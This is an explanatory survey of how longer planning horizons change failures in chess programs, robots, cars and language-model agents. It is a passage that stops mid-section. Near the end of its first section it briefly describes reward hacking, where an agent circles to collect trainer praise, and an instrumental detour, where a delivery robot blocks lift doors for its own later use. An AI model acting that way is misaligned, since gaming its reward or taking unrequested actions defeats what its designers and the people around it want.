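# How lengthening planning horizons in autonomous systems changed their failure modes

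## What a planning horizon is, and how short ones fail

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Chess programs, mobile robots and self-driving cars are examples. So are language-model agents, which produce text but can also run code, open files and operate other software. A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when choosing its next action. Designers have been lengthening that horizon since the early game-playing programs, mainly because systems with short horizons fail in ways that are easy to recognise but hard to patch.

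The search depth of a chess program and the length of task a language model can complete do not belong on one scale. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) reported that the best chess programs of the day looked five ply ahead, a ply being one move by one player. Half a century later METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. By November of that year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Task length measures how much work a task contains, and a model may get through that work without looking far ahead.

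### How a system plans

A planner needs a description of its situation (the state), a set of possible actions, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) describes a system that takes action a in state s, receives reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state f(s, a). The system tries to collect as much total reward as possible. If it has its own version of f, called a world model, it can work out where an action would lead before taking it. Engineers may write this model by hand, or a learning algorithm may fit it to data. Applying the model repeatedly produces a rollout, which is a sequence of imagined future states. The system plans by scoring many rollouts and acting on the best one.

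*Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation* (Fuke, Endo and colleagues, 2024) tests a robot controller that shows the whole procedure at a small scale. The state is the robot's position on a plane and its heading. The actions are a forward speed of up to 1 metre per second and a turning rate. The world model is a few lines of hand-written geometry, which add speed times direction times 0.1 seconds to the old position. At each step the controller takes its current plan, adds random noise to make 1,000 variants, and runs every variant through the model. It gives each rollout a penalty, which is a negative reward. This is mostly the squared distance to the goal, summed over all the steps, with a large addition for touching an obstacle. The new plan is an average of the variants, with weights that shrink exponentially as the penalty rises, so the rollouts with the lowest penalties dominate.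 With rollouts of 50 steps, the controller looks five seconds ahead, or five metres of travel at most.

### Five quantities that share a name

Those five seconds are the robot's planning horizon. Its *commitment length*, meaning how much of a plan it carries out before it observes again and replans, is only one step of 0.1 seconds. Control engineers call this pattern receding-horizon control. A chess program similarly commits to one move and then searches again, however deep its search.

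The *optimisation horizon* is how far into the future rewards count in determining which actions training reinforces. Suppose training reinforces each move of a game-playing agent according to the points scored over the next ten moves. The trained agent may not look ahead at all when it plays, and may only react to what is on the screen in ways that scored well over ten moves during training.

*Task length* is how many steps, or how much skilled-human time, a task needs, whether or not the system plans that far ahead. METR measures task length, although it calls its figures "time horizons". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to that human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR says the typical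 task of several hours resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up a new problem. Memory and persistence help with such work, and much of it could be done by responding to one error message at a time.

*Run length* is how long a system acts before a person checks its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) approximates it for the company's programming agent, Claude Code, by timing each turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

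These quantities can differ widely, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period. METR put its task length at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Neither figure is the planning horizon, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, since METR measured task difficulty in a test without human interaction, whereas Claude Code users interrupt and the agent stops to ask questions. Models are also several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

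So evidence about one of the five may not apply to the others. If agents misbehave more on longer tasks, it might be because they plan further ahead, but it might equally be because nobody looked at their work for an hour, because more steps gave them more chances to go wrong, or because their training rewarded something different.

### Discounting the future

The optimisation horizon rarely has a sharp edge. The usual way to set it is with a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is then worth

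r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every reward in an endless stream equals 1, this adds up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as counting that many steps in full and ignoring the rest. Hence the name *effective horizon* for 1/(1−γ), the rough number of future steps that matter. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. (Laidlaw and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, roughly the depth of lookahead that a problem demands.)

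Suppose an agent discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step and can either take a reward of 1 now or wait four steps for a reward of 10. The later reward is worth 10γ⁴ now, which is more than 1 only if γ exceeds about 0.56. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 0.625, so the agent takes the 1, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth about 6.6, so the agent waits.

At the break-even point the effective horizon is only about 2.3 steps, but a reward four steps away can still match the reward of 1 because it is ten times as large. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, while a planning horizon excludes everything beyond it. A planner whose rollouts stop after three steps will therefore take the reward of 1 at any value of γ, unless its scoring includes some indication of what comes later.

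Knox and Stone, who studied agents that learn from rewards given by human trainers, call an agent myopic when it heavily discounts future reward. They found evidence in favour of myopia for some tasks, so it is not always a defect. Its bad reputation comes from the failures described below.

### Dead ends

A robot driving towards a goal meets a wide wall, and every way round it first leads away from the goal. Say the robot is five metres from the goal at the wall, and the detour would take it out to seven metres before bringing it closer. If the penalty at each step is the squared distance to the goal, standing still adds 25 per step and the first part of the detour adds up to 49. The detour scores better only if the rollout includes enough of the final stretch, where the penalties are small, to make up for the larger ones at the start. If the rollouts end too early, standing still scores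 best and the robot stays where it is. Engineers call such a place a local minimum, because the penalty there is lower than anywhere nearby but still higher than at the goal.

Fuke and colleagues ran something close to a controlled test of this by simulating the controller described above from 24 starting states, first with 50-step rollouts and then with 150. The longer horizon raised the success rate from 21% to 42% at the widest wall and from 67% to 92% at a medium wall. At a short wall both versions always succeeded. The simulator used the same equations of motion as the controller's world model, so an inaccurate model cannot explain the failures. The longer horizon also roughly tripled computation time per step, to about 0.13 seconds, which is longer than the 0.1-second step the controller was planning.

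Other remedies worked better at the widest wall. A controller with the short horizon reached the goal every time when a route planner called A* first found a path across a complete map. A* in a sense has the longest horizon, since it plans the entire trip, but it plans on a crude grid that leaves out how the robot moves. Fuke and colleagues' own method kept the 50-step horizon and raised success to 88% by adding a cost-function term that pushes the robot away from the trap. But the method depended on knowing where the trap was, and the robot failed to reach the goal in a further experiment where the method was given the wrong location.

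Robots with no lookahead can get stuck. In a textbook example from Runestone Academy, a robot steers by combining a pull toward its goal with a push away from obstacles. When it enters a U-shaped alley with the goal behind the end wall, the pull and push cancel out and the robot stops. Ground vehicles still use methods of this kind. According to *Local Minima Prediction using Dynamic Bayesian Filtering for UGV Navigation* (2025), these methods need little computation, are easy for remote supervisors to understand, and work well most of the time.

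Better hardware has not eliminated the problem. In simulations for *DPNet* (2026), two existing drone planners flew towards openings that looked attractive locally but turned out to be closed. On the hard courses, one succeeded in 76% of trials and the other in 47%. The short planning horizon is only part of the explanation. The drones also had a limited view of their surroundings, and a planner cannot route around a dead end that is missing from its map, however many steps it simulates. *DPNet* therefore adds a predictor that flags a likely dead end before the drone enters it.

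### The horizon effect in chess

A chess program usually cannot search to the end of the game. It stops at some depth and applies a static evaluation, a formula that counts the pieces and adds points for good placement. The program cannot take into account anything the formula does not register in that position. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term *horizon effect* for errors caused by this interaction between the stopping rule and the evaluation.

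The standard example, from Berliner's 1974 thesis, uses a three-ply search. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, a further pawn advance traps it, and the search correctly counts the bishop as lost. The search then considers pushing a white pawn to attack a black knight. Black's best answer is to take that pawn, and White retreats the bishop on the third and last ply. No capture now wins the bishop, so the evaluation treats it as saved and counts only the pawn as lost. Black can still play the trapping move one ply later. Once Black has taken the pawn, the program faces the same threat again and next tries giving up a rook for a bishop, which delays the loss a little more. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

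A program can also make the opposite mistake and take a gain too early. In one of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion, and a quiet bishop manoeuvre would force it through to queen. A three-ply search instead pushes the pawn immediately and trades it for a knight, because the promotion lies beyond its horizon. Searching again after every move does not undo such mistakes, because the pawn is already gone when the program next searches, two ply later.

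Programs of the early 1970s already had a partial fix, called *quiescence search*. If the main search ends with White's queen taking a defended rook, a plain count of the pieces puts White a rook ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Quiescence search therefore checks whether the final position is quiet, meaning that no captures are pending, before scoring it. If the position isn't quiet, the program plays out the captures before applying the formula, assuming best play by both sides and letting either side decline a capture that would hurt it. This extra search stays small enough to be practical because it considers little besides captures.

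Quiescence search is too narrow to catch the decisive move in the bishop example, a pawn advance that captures nothing. Greenblatt's 1967 program added another check, which extended any newly preferred line by two ply to see whether the improvement lasted. The check caught threats that took one move to carry out but missed those that took two. Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon was not an adequate cure and proposed applying the same rules to the main search and the quiescence search. Nearly two decades later, in a 1992 article quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

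Berliner's diagnosis also fits the robot at the wall: the failure comes from combining a short horizon with a score that misjudges what lies beyond it. With a perfect evaluation, a chess program would need to search only one ply. The robot could get out with very short rollouts if its score measured the true route around the wall instead of the straight-line distance. Such scores are hard to write, though, and for a long time it was easier to extend the lookahead.

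### What a longer horizon asks of a system

A planner that looks further ahead needs a world model that stays accurate over more steps. It also needs a reward that describes what the designers want in more situations, including ones they never anticipated. Where the reward doesn't do this, the system can engage in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what the designers wanted. A mild example occurs when agents learn from human trainers. People tend to praise more than they criticize, so an agent that values the future highly can do better by going round in circles and collecting praise than by finishing the task. A myopic agent is less prone to this.

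To escape a dead end, a robot must be able to take a step away from its goal because that step helps it reach the goal later. The same ability allows an *instrumental detour*, an action nobody asked for that the robot takes because it makes a later goal easier to reach. A delivery robot that blocked the lift doors to keep the lift for its next trip would be taking an instrumental detour. A robot that planned only five seconds ahead would have no reason to do this. Which failures replace dead ends and delaying moves as the horizon grows, and does the longer horizon cause them, or does something else that changed at the same time?

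## 1970s to 1990s: deeper search and longer plans with hand-built models

The obvious fix for a chess program that misses what lies beyond its horizon is to search deeper, and for a long time this worked very well. In 1982 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs matched versions of the chess program Belle against one another, each searching one ply deeper than the last but otherwise identical. According to Kaindl's *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, an extra ply added about 250 points to the program's Elo rating, a lead that gives a player an expected score of about 80%. The eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version 16½ to 3½.

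Most researchers assumed that the same would hold for other games. Around 1980 two of them, working independently, found that it does not.

### Games in which deeper search plays worse

A program that searches several ply ahead must carry the scores at the end of the search back to the moves it is choosing between. The standard rule, minimax, gives each position the score of the best continuation for the player to move, which is the highest score when the program moves and the lowest when the opponent does. Don Beal analysed this rule in 1980 with a simple mathematical model and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology* page, was surprised to find the backed-up scores slightly less trustworthy than the raw evaluations. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random, an effect Nau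 called pathology.

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, worked through the smallest case. Suppose the evaluation mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, in one position in ten, and the player to move has two moves. If both moves lose, a one-ply search is right only when the evaluation gets both resulting positions right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the error rate rises from 10% to 19%. If one move wins and the other loses, the search is wrong only when the evaluation misses the win and judges the losing move correctly, which happens 9% of the time. If both moves win, the error rate falls to 1%.

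Searching a ply deeper therefore helps in won positions and hurts in lost ones. A position won for one player is lost for the other, so a deep search passes through both kinds. If every won position in a game has exactly one winning move, the same arithmetic gives an error that rises from 10% to about 17% after two ply and 27% after four. All this assumes that the evaluation's mistakes in different positions are independent.

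Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed the effect in a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid randomly filled with ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. If it holds a one, whoever moved last wins. The natural way to evaluate a position is to count the ones still on the board. Nau calculated how often a program picks the right move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. The table gives the results with 14 moves left, next to simulation results for a variant of the game.

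| Search depth (ply) | Correct choices, Pearl's game | Correct choices, variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

At twelve ply the program does no better than chance. At thirteen it would play perfectly, because only two squares are then left and the last player wins if either holds a one, so the count settles the result. The deeper searches chose worse even though they relied on a more accurate evaluation, so a deteriorating evaluation cannot be the reason. Counting the ones, without deeper search, finds the right move 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% of the time with three left.

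The variant changes only how the board is filled in, keeping the same rules and evaluation. Nau assigned +1 or −1 at random to every branch of the game tree and put a one in each final square where the branches leading to it added up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar prospects, whereas in Pearl's original game the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated. With this change, looking further ahead improved play instead of making it worse.

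### Why chess mostly escapes

Neighbouring positions in chess also resemble each other, because a move changes the place of only a piece or two. In 1983 Pearl doubted that this was enough to stop minimax from amplifying errors. Pearl pointed out that one stupid move can ruin almost any strong chess position, so neighbours may differ greatly in value. Pearl suggested that minimax does amplify errors in chess, but that traps mask the effect. Traps are moves that end the game early, so a program can score them without error.

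Kaindl rejected both halves of the argument. A program that searches every move spends most of its time on positions that follow stupid moves, where one side is usually so far ahead that another blunder would not change who is winning. As for traps, finished games usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions the program MERLIN searched in a world championship, and lookahead helps even when a search reaches no finished games. Kaindl attributed the benefit to tactics, because a deeper search finds forced wins of material that the evaluation formula cannot recognise.

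Wilson and colleagues credit Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko with another explanation, drawn from the endgame of king and rook against king. Deeper search there made the scores less accurate but the moves better. The errors shifted all the scores in the same direction, so the moves kept their order.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) tested how these factors combine. Pathology was worst when a game had many possible moves and little similarity between nearby positions, and the program's evaluation used few distinct scores. Chess has many possible moves, but it mostly avoids pathology because its positions change gradually and most chess programs use thousands of distinct scores. Nau and colleagues still found pathological situations in two chess endgames, in a modified form of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, where a single player slides numbered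 tiles.

A program could in principle look ahead only where it helps. Wilson and colleagues built one that estimates the error of each backed-up score and keeps the raw evaluation wherever that is more reliable. It showed no pathology in any of their tests, including 10,000 rounds of Pearl's game in which ordinary minimax got worse as it searched deeper. But it has to examine the whole tree, so it can't use the shortcuts that let chess programs search deeply.

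### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method that the Go program AlphaGo made famous in 2016, has no fixed depth. It adds one position to its tree at a time and scores a move by the average of everything found beneath it. To decide where to look next, it picks the move with the highest value of

average score + c √(log n / m)

where n counts the visits to the current position and m the visits to the position after the move. The second term favours neglected moves, and the constant c sets how strongly.

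Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested this method on artificial games. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and an adjustable critical rate sets the chance that any other move loses it. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, using a depth of 50 ply in the main experiments, and ran the search for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. To imitate the errors of a real evaluation, they drew scores from those that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. They divided the accuracy at each number of iterations by the accuracy at 10, so a ratio below 1 means that more search made the choice of move less accurate.

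At a critical rate of 1, the search was pathological whatever the other settings. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a high c, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that at a critical rate of 1, a large enough c produces pathology even when the program scores every position perfectly. The search then spreads evenly over the tree, and far enough down, the share of won positions beneath a good move approaches the share beneath a bad one, so the two moves' averages become nearly the same. The proof needs a c of more than six million for 100,000 iterations, when values near 1 are usual, but pathology appeared in the experiments at far lower values.

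Nguyen and Ramanujan used 20-ply Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth and estimated that 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But the rate changes during a chess game, while their model keeps it fixed. They left open whether the effect occurs outside artificial games, and they advise anyone using the method to plot accuracy against search effort before relying on more search.

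### Shakey's plans and Brooks's objection

A game program's model contains the correct rules, so it can predict exactly where every piece will stand after any sequence of moves, however long. A robot's model is not guaranteed to predict the results of its actions correctly.

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that could plan a long series of actions before it moved. Its planner, STRIPS, worked on a list of facts, such as which room the robot was in and which doors were open. The designers described each action by the facts that must be true beforehand and those it makes true or false. To go through a door, the robot must be next to it and the door must be open; afterwards the robot is in the second room and no longer in the first. STRIPS treated all other facts as unchanged and searched for a series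 of actions that led from the current facts to the goal.

In the best-known demonstration, an operator told Shakey to push a block off a platform that the robot could not climb. Shakey pushed a ramp up to the platform, rolled up it and pushed the block off. Nobody had told it to move the ramp. This was an instrumental step, but a harmless one that the designers had hoped for. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, could combine only actions that the designers had written down, which left little room for unwelcome ones.

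The plans failed for more mundane reasons. Wheels slipped, and the robot ended up away from where its model placed it. A block could slide sideways while the robot pushed it, or someone could move it. Later actions in the plan then depended on conditions that no longer held. If each action works 95% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a plan of ten actions succeeds about 60% of the time and a plan of twenty about 36%.

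Shakey's designers knew this and added a program called PLANEX, which checked before each action which part of the plan still applied. It could repeat a step, skip one or call STRIPS again. But PLANEX used the same list of facts, so it missed any change the robot's sensors had not registered. The designers also made the world easier to model, with evenly lit walls, dark skirting boards to mark the edge of the floor, and large painted blocks.

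Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot does better to consult the world directly than to maintain a model of it that goes out of date. From the mid-1980s, his group built robots that ran several simple behaviours at once, in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a higher one could steer it towards distant places. One of these robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between the fingers, and when the hand closed, the arm pulled back. If a person put a can into the hand partway through the task, Herbert would carry on as usual, because it had no plan that the interruption could disrupt.

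A robot that doesn't plan can't follow an outdated plan, but it also can't fetch a ramp, because nothing it senses at the platform would prompt it to look for one. It is also liable to get stuck in the U-shaped alley described earlier. In a 1991 reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued more generally that some tasks depend on things the robot cannot currently sense, such as a danger it should take precautions against now.

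### Keeping the long plan and revising it

Researchers also kept making long plans but replaced them when they proved wrong. *Learning in Real-Time Search* (Bulitko and Lee, 2006) describes the usual scheme for a robot that starts without a map. The robot treats all unknown ground as clear and plans a complete route to the goal. When it encounters an obstacle, it adds the obstacle to its map and plans a new route from its current position. The D* algorithm, published in the mid-1990s, reduced the computation this required by reusing parts of the previous search. Roboticists used it in a US military programme for unmanned ground vehicles and for a Mars rover. The scheme suits robots that move slowly compared with how fast they plan.

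How often a system replans can matter more than how far it looks. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, ran 1,000 pathfinding problems on five maps from a commercial computer game, with lookahead of one to ten moves. Their program searched to the chosen depth, then moved all the way to the most promising square at the edge of the searched area before searching again. In 92.8% of the problems, looking one move further produced a longer path at one or more depths.

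When Luštrek and Bulitko tested squares one at a time, however, a deeper search turned a good first move into a bad one in only 3.9% of them. Much of the apparent harm from looking further ahead in the main experiment came from committing to more moves at a time, since a program that looked ten moves ahead also walked ten moves before searching again. When they made it search after every move, the share of problems with any pathology fell from 92.8% to 39.8%. For lookaheads of more than one move, the paths also became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter, although the program had to examine up to 4.5 times as many squares per problem.

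Some of it came instead from how the program estimated the remaining distance. It ignored obstacles, so its estimates were never too high and sometimes far too low. A deeper search compares more squares and is more likely to find one whose estimate is far too low. The program chooses squares with low estimates, so it heads for that one.

### Receding-horizon control and the safe stop

Oil refineries and chemical plants began using receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, in the 1970s. At each step the controller measures the current state x₀ and looks for the actions u₀ to u_{N−1} that minimise

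cost(x₀, u₀) + cost(x₁, u₁) + … + cost(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)

Here the world model predicts each state from the one before, and V estimates the costs after the window. The actions must respect physical limits, such as how far a valve can open. Like the robot controller described earlier, this one carries out only u₀ before it measures again and replans. Every plan starts from a fresh measurement, so a wheel slip spoils one step and the next plan allows for it.

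A controller can still crash because its planning window ends too soon. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Suppose a wall stands 10.5 metres ahead, and the controller plans one second into the future and slows down only to avoid a collision within that second. At a steady 10 m/s the car would finish the second half a metre short of the wall, so the controller keeps its speed. When it replans 0.1 seconds later, the wall is 9.5 metres away, the car still needs 10 metres to stop, and a crash is unavoidable.

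The crash is still outside the planning window. A plan that brakes as hard as possible ends one second later with the car moving at 5 m/s, 2 metres from the wall. The controller accepts this plan, although the car would need another 2.5 metres to stop. Even with full braking from now on, the car hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. Frequent replanning does not help, because the step that made the crash unavoidable came from a plan that was accurate over its full length.

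A window of 2.1 seconds would prevent this crash, but at 20 m/s the car needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop, so the same window would be too short. A terminal constraint is more dependable. It requires every plan to end in a safe state, which for the car means stopped short of the wall. Each plan now consists of one second of freely chosen driving, followed by full braking to a standstill. At 10.5 metres from the wall, the controller must start slowing the car immediately, because holding its speed for another 0.1 seconds would leave only 9.5 metres for a stop that takes 10.

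The constraint protects the car at later steps too. Suppose the controller has a plan that ends in a standstill, and carries out its first step. It can then follow the rest of that plan and stand still for one more step, so it has an acceptable plan at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every step after that. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. The window can be short because safety now depends on the stop at the end of the plan.

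*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to a robot steered by a neural network that is still learning. Before each action, a program simulates the robot taking it and then following a backup policy that brings the robot to a halt. If the simulated robot cannot reach safety within a fixed number of steps, the program blocks the action. In earlier versions of the method, the robot then halted, so it tended to stop in front of obstacles it could have driven around. In the new version, it searches for a way around them, passing only through states from which it could still halt safely. Across 13 benchmarks, the new program intervened 76% less often than the earlier method, and the robots earned 29% more reward.

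The proof assumes that each action has exactly one outcome and that the program can simulate it correctly. The car's guarantee depends on the same assumptions. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 10.5 metres from the wall hits it at 4 m/s, even though every plan ended in a safe stop. An engineer can have the controller always assume 4 m/s², but then the car starts braking about 2.5 metres earlier than it needs to on a dry road. The safe state also has to remain safe. A car stopped in front of a wall can stay there indefinitely, but in a motorway lane or a crowded street its safety depends on what other people do next, so the controller has to model that too.

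## From 2010: robots and cars that plan around predicted movements

People move, so a robot crossing a busy corridor has to predict where everyone will be by the time it reaches them. In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, a failure that comes from acting on such predictions. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes the original definition: once the surroundings become complex enough, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe". The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

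### How looking further ahead can freeze a robot

Suppose two people are walking towards a robot side by side, 3 metres apart, and the robot needs a 1-metre gap to pass between them. The robot measures their positions exactly, but its world model allows for each person to drift sideways at up to 0.4 metres per second. The space that is certain to stay clear therefore shrinks by 0.8 metres every second. After 2.5 seconds it is only just wide enough for the robot, and after 3.75 seconds there is none left.

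If the robot would meet the two people in four seconds, a planner that plans four seconds ahead finds no safe way between them, while one that plans two seconds ahead finds nothing in the way, and the robot drives on. One second before the meeting, the two-second planner recalculates from new measurements and finds 2.2 metres of clear space if the people have kept to their paths. With the four-second planner, the robot would lose only a little time in an otherwise empty hall, because the gap would reappear as the people came closer. In a crowd there are always more people four seconds away, so the robot stays where it is.

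Here a longer planning horizon is enough to cause the failure, even with the same robot, people and world model. This happens only because the predicted positions spread out over time and the planner rejects any path on which a collision is possible. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) calls this spreading an "uncertainty explosion". Each prediction allows for a wide range of movements, and together they cover every path the robot could take.

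Cutting the horizon to two seconds would get this robot moving, but it might then enter a crowd that is closing up and get boxed in, like the robot at the wall. Researchers mostly tried to narrow the predictions instead. According to Fan and colleagues, some made the robot replan repeatedly, some made its plans account for the measurements it would take later, and others built more accurate models of how individual people walk.

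### Why perfect predictions are not enough

Better models of individuals cannot solve the whole problem. Suppose a robot could predict, with no uncertainty, where everyone would walk if it were not there. If the people coming towards it will keep 0.7 metres between them and it needs 1 metre, it will still find no way through. In a real corridor each person would move over by 15 centimetres without thinking about it, but the robot stops or sets off on a long detour before they can.

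What the robot lacks is a model of how people respond to it. Sun and colleagues show the difference with one robot and one pedestrian who reach a doorway from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. Write x_r for the robot's path and x_h for the human's. P_r and P_h measure how much each prefers a given path, and are highest for the path each would take with nobody in the way. S measures how safe two paths are together, and γ is the least safety the planner accepts. Leaving out the terms for the door frame, a robot that predicts first and plans afterwards solves two problems in turn:

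x_h* = the path that maximises P_h(x_h)

x_r* = the path that maximises P_r(x_r), subject to S(x_r, x_h*) ≥ γ

The first line puts the pedestrian in the middle of the doorway, and the second has to work around that. The robot swerves out of the way although the pedestrian would probably have left it some room. A planner that models cooperation chooses both paths at once:

(x_r*, x_h*) = the pair of paths that maximises P_r(x_r) + P_h(x_h), subject to S(x_r, x_h) > γ

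Now the pedestrian's path can change too. If a small step to one side barely inconveniences the pedestrian and saves the robot a long detour, the best pair of paths includes that step.

This helps only if the planner accurately estimates how willing people are to give way. Sun and colleagues also consider a planner that estimates this willingness in open space and assumes it stays the same at the door. That planner predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and dash through the gap, and it plans a similarly aggressive path for the robot. In their own version, the estimate changes at every step of the plan, and the robot and pedestrian pass through the door together. They call this an anecdotal case study. It illustrates the mechanism with a simulated pedestrian but does not measure how often real people would step aside.

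Robots perform badly around people well before they stop completely. Sun and colleagues cite one experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not stop completely until density reached 0.55. They consider an autonomous car creeping across a junction a mild case of the same problem.

Robots can also learn to coordinate with people without an explicit model of cooperation. Fan and colleagues trained a robot's steering to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) uses prediction to avoid trouble early, without assuming that people will cooperate. It works out which pedestrians are converging on the robot's path, draws a zone around the places they will soon reach, and turns the robot away from that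 zone by the smallest angle that works. It cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. But it was designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, and Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that above a certain density it is hard to avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate.

### How far ahead a car should look

A car has to plan around other people at much higher speeds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how driving software has moved from separate programs for perception, prediction and planning towards neural networks trained together to produce a good final plan. It also warns against judging such a system by how closely its planned path matches a recorded human drive, since this often fails to measure whether the car avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. A better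 test is to have the software drive a simulated car, where each action affects what the car meets next.

Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* to find out how far ahead a car needs to predict. They found that earlier researchers had usually used whatever prediction length their data allowed, which is between three and eight seconds for popular collections of recorded traffic.

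In the simulation, a pedestrian crossed from the right in front of a car travelling at 30, 40 or 50 km/h. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues combined the three car speeds with 100 walking speeds and 22 horizons from zero to 20 seconds, for a total of 6,600 runs. The car used receding-horizon control and planned exactly as far ahead as it predicted. Its predictions were always correct because the simulator supplied the pedestrian's future path, so the experiment tested the effect of horizon length without the usual prediction errors.

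| Car speed | Shortest horizon without collisions | Horizon with least delay | Horizon with most comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.2 s | 7 s | 15 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 8 s | 15 s |

Avoiding a collision takes little foresight. At 50 km/h a car covers about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, and it can stop in that distance by braking at a little over 4 m/s². Passengers dislike braking that hard, and Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues counted braking as comfortable only below 0.89 m/s². At that rate a full stop from 50 km/h takes almost 16 seconds, which helps to explain why comfort kept improving up to a horizon of 15 seconds. Horizons of about two seconds gave the longest delays, up to 17.5% of the journey time at 50 km/h. Presumably the car reacted to the pedestrian early enough to brake, but too late to let them cross by slowing slightly.

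Extending the planning horizon to 20 seconds made the car's braking uncomfortable. Engineers had set the planner to produce 20 new plans per second. With a 10-second horizon, it sometimes slowed to between 12 and 20, which caused only small jolts. With a 20-second horizon, the rate dropped below 10 per second, and the car's acceleration swung back and forth. The predictions were still perfect, but the planner had more to compute, so the car followed each plan for longer before correcting it. In effect, the longer planning horizon had also increased the commitment length. A faster computer would allow a longer horizon before this problem appeared, but Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether horizons beyond 15 seconds would help or hurt if computing time were not a constraint.

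They also leave the problem of inaccurate predictions, which are the reason robots freeze, for later work. So the 11.8 seconds they recommend as a general guideline is best read as a horizon for planners with good enough predictions. A planner with poor predictions might do better with a shorter horizon.

### How often it should replan

In the pathfinding experiments of the previous section, searching again after every move made the paths much shorter, but the results for driving are less clear. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning*, Guo, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on recorded human driving to plan a car's path and predict the paths of the vehicles around it. They tested the simulated car in 1,118 traffic scenes, varying how long it followed each plan before making a new one.

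Longer intervals led to fewer cars driving off the road but more collisions. The best overall score came at about two seconds, twenty times the shortest interval tested.

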